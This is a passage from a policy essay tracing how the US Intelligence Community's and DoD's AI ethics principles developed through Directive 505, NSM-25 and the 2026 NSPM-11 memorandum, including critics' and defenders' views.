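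Common ideas do not rule out influence from DoD either. By March 2020 DoD's principles were among the best-known examples, and ODNI officials who worked with the JAIC must have been familiar with them. This may have made them more confident in their own list or affected some of its wording. But the lists' shared themes were available from many other sources, so ODNI could have written much the same six principles even if DoD had never adopted its five.

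## How far did the principles spread, and what force do they have now?

After 2020 the principles spread mainly because presidents and Congress told agencies to follow them. Officials from different agencies also worked together on later rules, but evidence that agencies copied one another is harder to find. Analysts have written little about how the principles moved between agencies. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, for example, compares two presidents' policies without discussing this. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the orders, laws and directives themselves.

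President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 set principles for civilian uses of AI. It exempted national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar work. It directed agencies to follow the guidelines that applied to those systems, naming DoD's and ODNI's as examples. It did not describe either set as the source of the other.

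President Biden put the Pentagon and the Intelligence Community under one set of rules in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, covered every intelligence agency and any other agency that used AI in a national security system. A companion framework prohibited some uses, which neither set of 2020 principles does. It also set minimum precautions for "high-impact" uses, such as using an AI system's output as a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger rights, safety or national security. Agencies had to weigh the benefits and risks of these uses, check the data, test the system and keep monitoring it, unless they granted a waiver.

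NSM-25 also required DoD and ODNI to coordinate. Their chief AI officers were to co-chair a group to look for ways to harmonise policy. The National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had to send their progress reports to both DoD and ODNI. This arrangement is much better documented than the contact between ODNI and the JAIC in 2020.

The IC's agencies also worked together on AI. In August 2024 the IC's AI chief, John Beieler, was overseeing a council of AI officers from all 18 agencies (17 before the Space Force joined) while the IC prepared its first AI directive. He told The Washington Times (2024) that the drafting group had grown out of a gathering of machine-learning professionals in the spy agencies more than five years earlier. The IC's specialists were therefore meeting before the Defense Innovation Board published its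 draft principles in October 2019, though Beieler didn't say whether they discussed ethics then.

### From an ethics guide to a binding directive

Federal law has referred to the IC principles since December 2022, when Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for how intelligence agencies buy, develop and use AI (50 U.S.C. § 3334m). The policies must be consistent with the IC principles and framework "or any successor guidance". Their stated aim is to speed up the adoption of AI.

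In December 2023 Congress added a list of policies that the Director had to establish within a year, including minimum guidelines for evaluating and auditing models. The Code shows no later amendment to the section, although published editions can lag behind new laws.

The law gives the principles only limited protection. It governs the Director's policies rather than each agency's systems. The Director can also replace the principles at any time, and Section 3334m doesn't specify what successor guidance must contain. A new version could drop the promise of public transparency, for instance, and ODNI's policies would then have to be consistent only with the weaker text.

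The agencies' own obligations come from ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 505. It dates from 17 January 2025, nearly four weeks after Congress's deadline and three days before Trump returned to office. The directive requires every intelligence agency to apply safeguards for civil liberties and privacy, including "adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics". It names the IC principles and framework, "or successor documents", as examples of that guidance.

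Making the framework binding doesn't achieve much by itself, because the framework consists mostly of questions and accepts almost any answer. The directive's other provisions are more important, since several of them turn a question from 2020 into an order:

| Question in the IC framework | Requirement in Directive 505 |
|---|---|
| How do agencies mark output as coming from AI? | Tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless secrecy or operations prevent it |
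| Who receives concerns about a system? | Set up procedures for reporting misuse, with anonymous complaints where appropriate |
| Which version produced which output? | Track where models come from and enter them in a central registry |
| How often should agencies check a system? | Audit systems periodically and let IC staff verify the results |
| What was the system designed for, and what not? | Evaluate and approve each system for the intended use or reuse |

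The last requirement addresses Huebner's worry about people reusing a tool for a new purpose. An agency that wanted to use a transcription tool on a different dialect from the one it was trained on would now need a process for deciding whether the tool was suitable. The directive still sets no maximum error rate. Staff must be able to reject an AI system's recommendations, but the policy provisions don't require an off switch.

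The directive also clarifies which rules apply to agencies that belong to both DoD and the IC. It exempts AI that a department supplies to its intelligence agency if the agency doesn't use it for intelligence or host it on IC networks. For example, scheduling software from DoD could fall under the DoD principles alone, while a tool for translating intercepted calls would fall under both sets.

The directive repeatedly refers to "unintended bias", which is DoD's term, instead of the framework's "undesired bias". The drafters may have taken the term from DoD, especially as the directive requires the IC's chief AI officer to collaborate with the department, but it is also an ordinary phrase. The change has little practical effect because the directive separately prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias and leaves bias in analysis to Directive 203, and the framework's own definition still applies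 through the ethics clause.

Beieler said in 2024 that the new rules should hold up whoever ran the government the following year. After Trump's executive orders of January 2025, including one that ended federal diversity programmes, ODNI made technical amendments to the directive but kept the ethics clause. The available copy is on an archived ODNI website that is no longer updated, so it would not show more recent changes.

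### DoD's principles and the new "Responsible AI"

The Secretary of Defense adopted DoD's AI principles by memorandum in February 2020, and the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021 as the basis of an approach called Responsible AI. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to particular offices. A later Secretary could presumably withdraw the principles by memorandum.

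The JAIC closed in 2022, and the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer took over its work. The office issues guidance, while the armed services and defense agencies carry out most of the plan and find the staff for it. The office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when DoD placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the office had supported Responsible AI since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum where DoD's components are supposed to resolve Responsible AI issues. These basics were still missing more than six years after DoD adopted the principles. By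 February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

In January 2026 DoD, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, issued a strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force and changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that the term means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. It also made the objectivity of models a primary criterion for buying them.

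"Clarified" understates this change. In 2021 Responsible AI meant limits that DoD placed on itself, but the strategy uses the term for removing limits that suppliers place on DoD. The two meanings are compatible, because a model without a supplier's restrictions can still be traceable, reliable and governable. GAO still defines Responsible AI as the way DoD implements its ethical principles. But suppliers' restrictions were an additional check, and without them more depends on DoD's own principles and on the law.

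According to Nguyen, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. DoD demanded use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. In 2018, by contrast, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven helped persuade DoD to commission ethical principles.

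### Does the 2026 memorandum cancel the IC principles?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". It doesn't define "associated guidance", and it mentions neither the DoD principles nor the IC principles.

The phrase clearly covers NSM-25's companion framework. It could also cover parts of Directive 505, which lists NSM-25's goals among its own. The directive requires impact assessments consistent with NSM-25 and a risk management framework that includes NSM-25's use restrictions and minimum precautions. Those provisions now refer to rules that no longer exist. ODNI could argue that the rules still apply because the directive adopted them, but an agency could equally argue that they have lapsed.

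The IC principles are more secure. ODNI published them in 2020, during Trump's first term and four years before NSM-25, so they are hard to describe as guidance associated with Biden's memorandum. Congress has also made them the standard for ODNI's policies, and a president can't repeal a law by memorandum. NSPM-11 itself must be carried out "consistent with applicable law". Even if ODNI withdrew the principles without replacing them, section 3334m would still refer to the 2020 guidance.

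NSPM-11 is more likely to affect the principles through the policies that follow it. It gave the White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. DoD and the intelligence agencies must then bring their own guidance into line with the memorandum. No policy had appeared publicly by early December, but NSPM-11 doesn't require publication, so the government may have issued one without announcing it. Under the memorandum, the new rules should be as consistent as is appropriate with those for civilian agencies, so they may draw more on the civilian rules than on either list from 2020.

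Any successor to the IC principles would come from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. He now also leads a White House task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

The IC's website still lists the principles and framework under their new "Super Intelligence" titles, but this is little evidence of their legal force, because the same page lists the NSM-25 framework, also renamed, months after Trump rescinded it. The renaming shouldn't affect section 3334m, because a retitled document is either the same guidance or its successor, and the law covers both. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the renaming order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

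It is unclear whether ODNI changed any of the text under the titles. The Intelligence Community (IC) framework is, by its own description, a "living document", yet a copy from earlier in 2026 was still labeled "Version 1.0, June 2020". The IC instead addressed newer technology in separate documents. One of them, listed on the IC's page, is interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

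### Critics and defenders of NSPM-11

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the administration made the change because NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that agencies lost concrete rules and got only general commitments. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the old framework prohibited certain uses and identified others for extra scrutiny, while NSPM-11 lists neither. EPIC wrote this four days after the signing, before the new governance policy was due. The deadline passed three months ago and no policy has been made public, so the criticism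 is stronger now than it was in June. It applies less to intelligence agencies, though, because Directive 505 still requires audits, complaint procedures and adherence to the IC principles.

EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because privacy law and the Constitution protect many noncitizens too. The wording can't remove those protections, but it could influence the guidance that agencies write. It is also narrower than the IC framework's term, "United States person information".

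Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, views the memorandum more favourably, arguing that it requires both speed and safeguards. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders standard methods for testing it. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties.

NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable applies to the whole national security enterprise, including the IC. It brings intelligence agencies closer to DoD's "governable" principle, the only DoD principle without a counterpart among the IC's six. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which could mean retraining it or restricting its use without switching it off. Nguyen therefore goes further than the text in concluding that a system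 must be "severable the moment it goes wrong".

The memorandum is more explicit about preventing companies from switching systems off. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Unless they grant a waiver, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In 2020, Shanahan had not proposed enforcing the DoD principles on contractors, at least at first. Suppliers now risk losing contracts, and this penalty could in theory apply to unreliable AI as well as to restrictions on its use.

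Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy. He thinks its emphasis on human accountability fits both Biden's memorandum and what experts in both parties have argued for years, but he questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen wants Congress to write the accountability rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, because the memorandum doesn't specify who decides what counts as unlawful.
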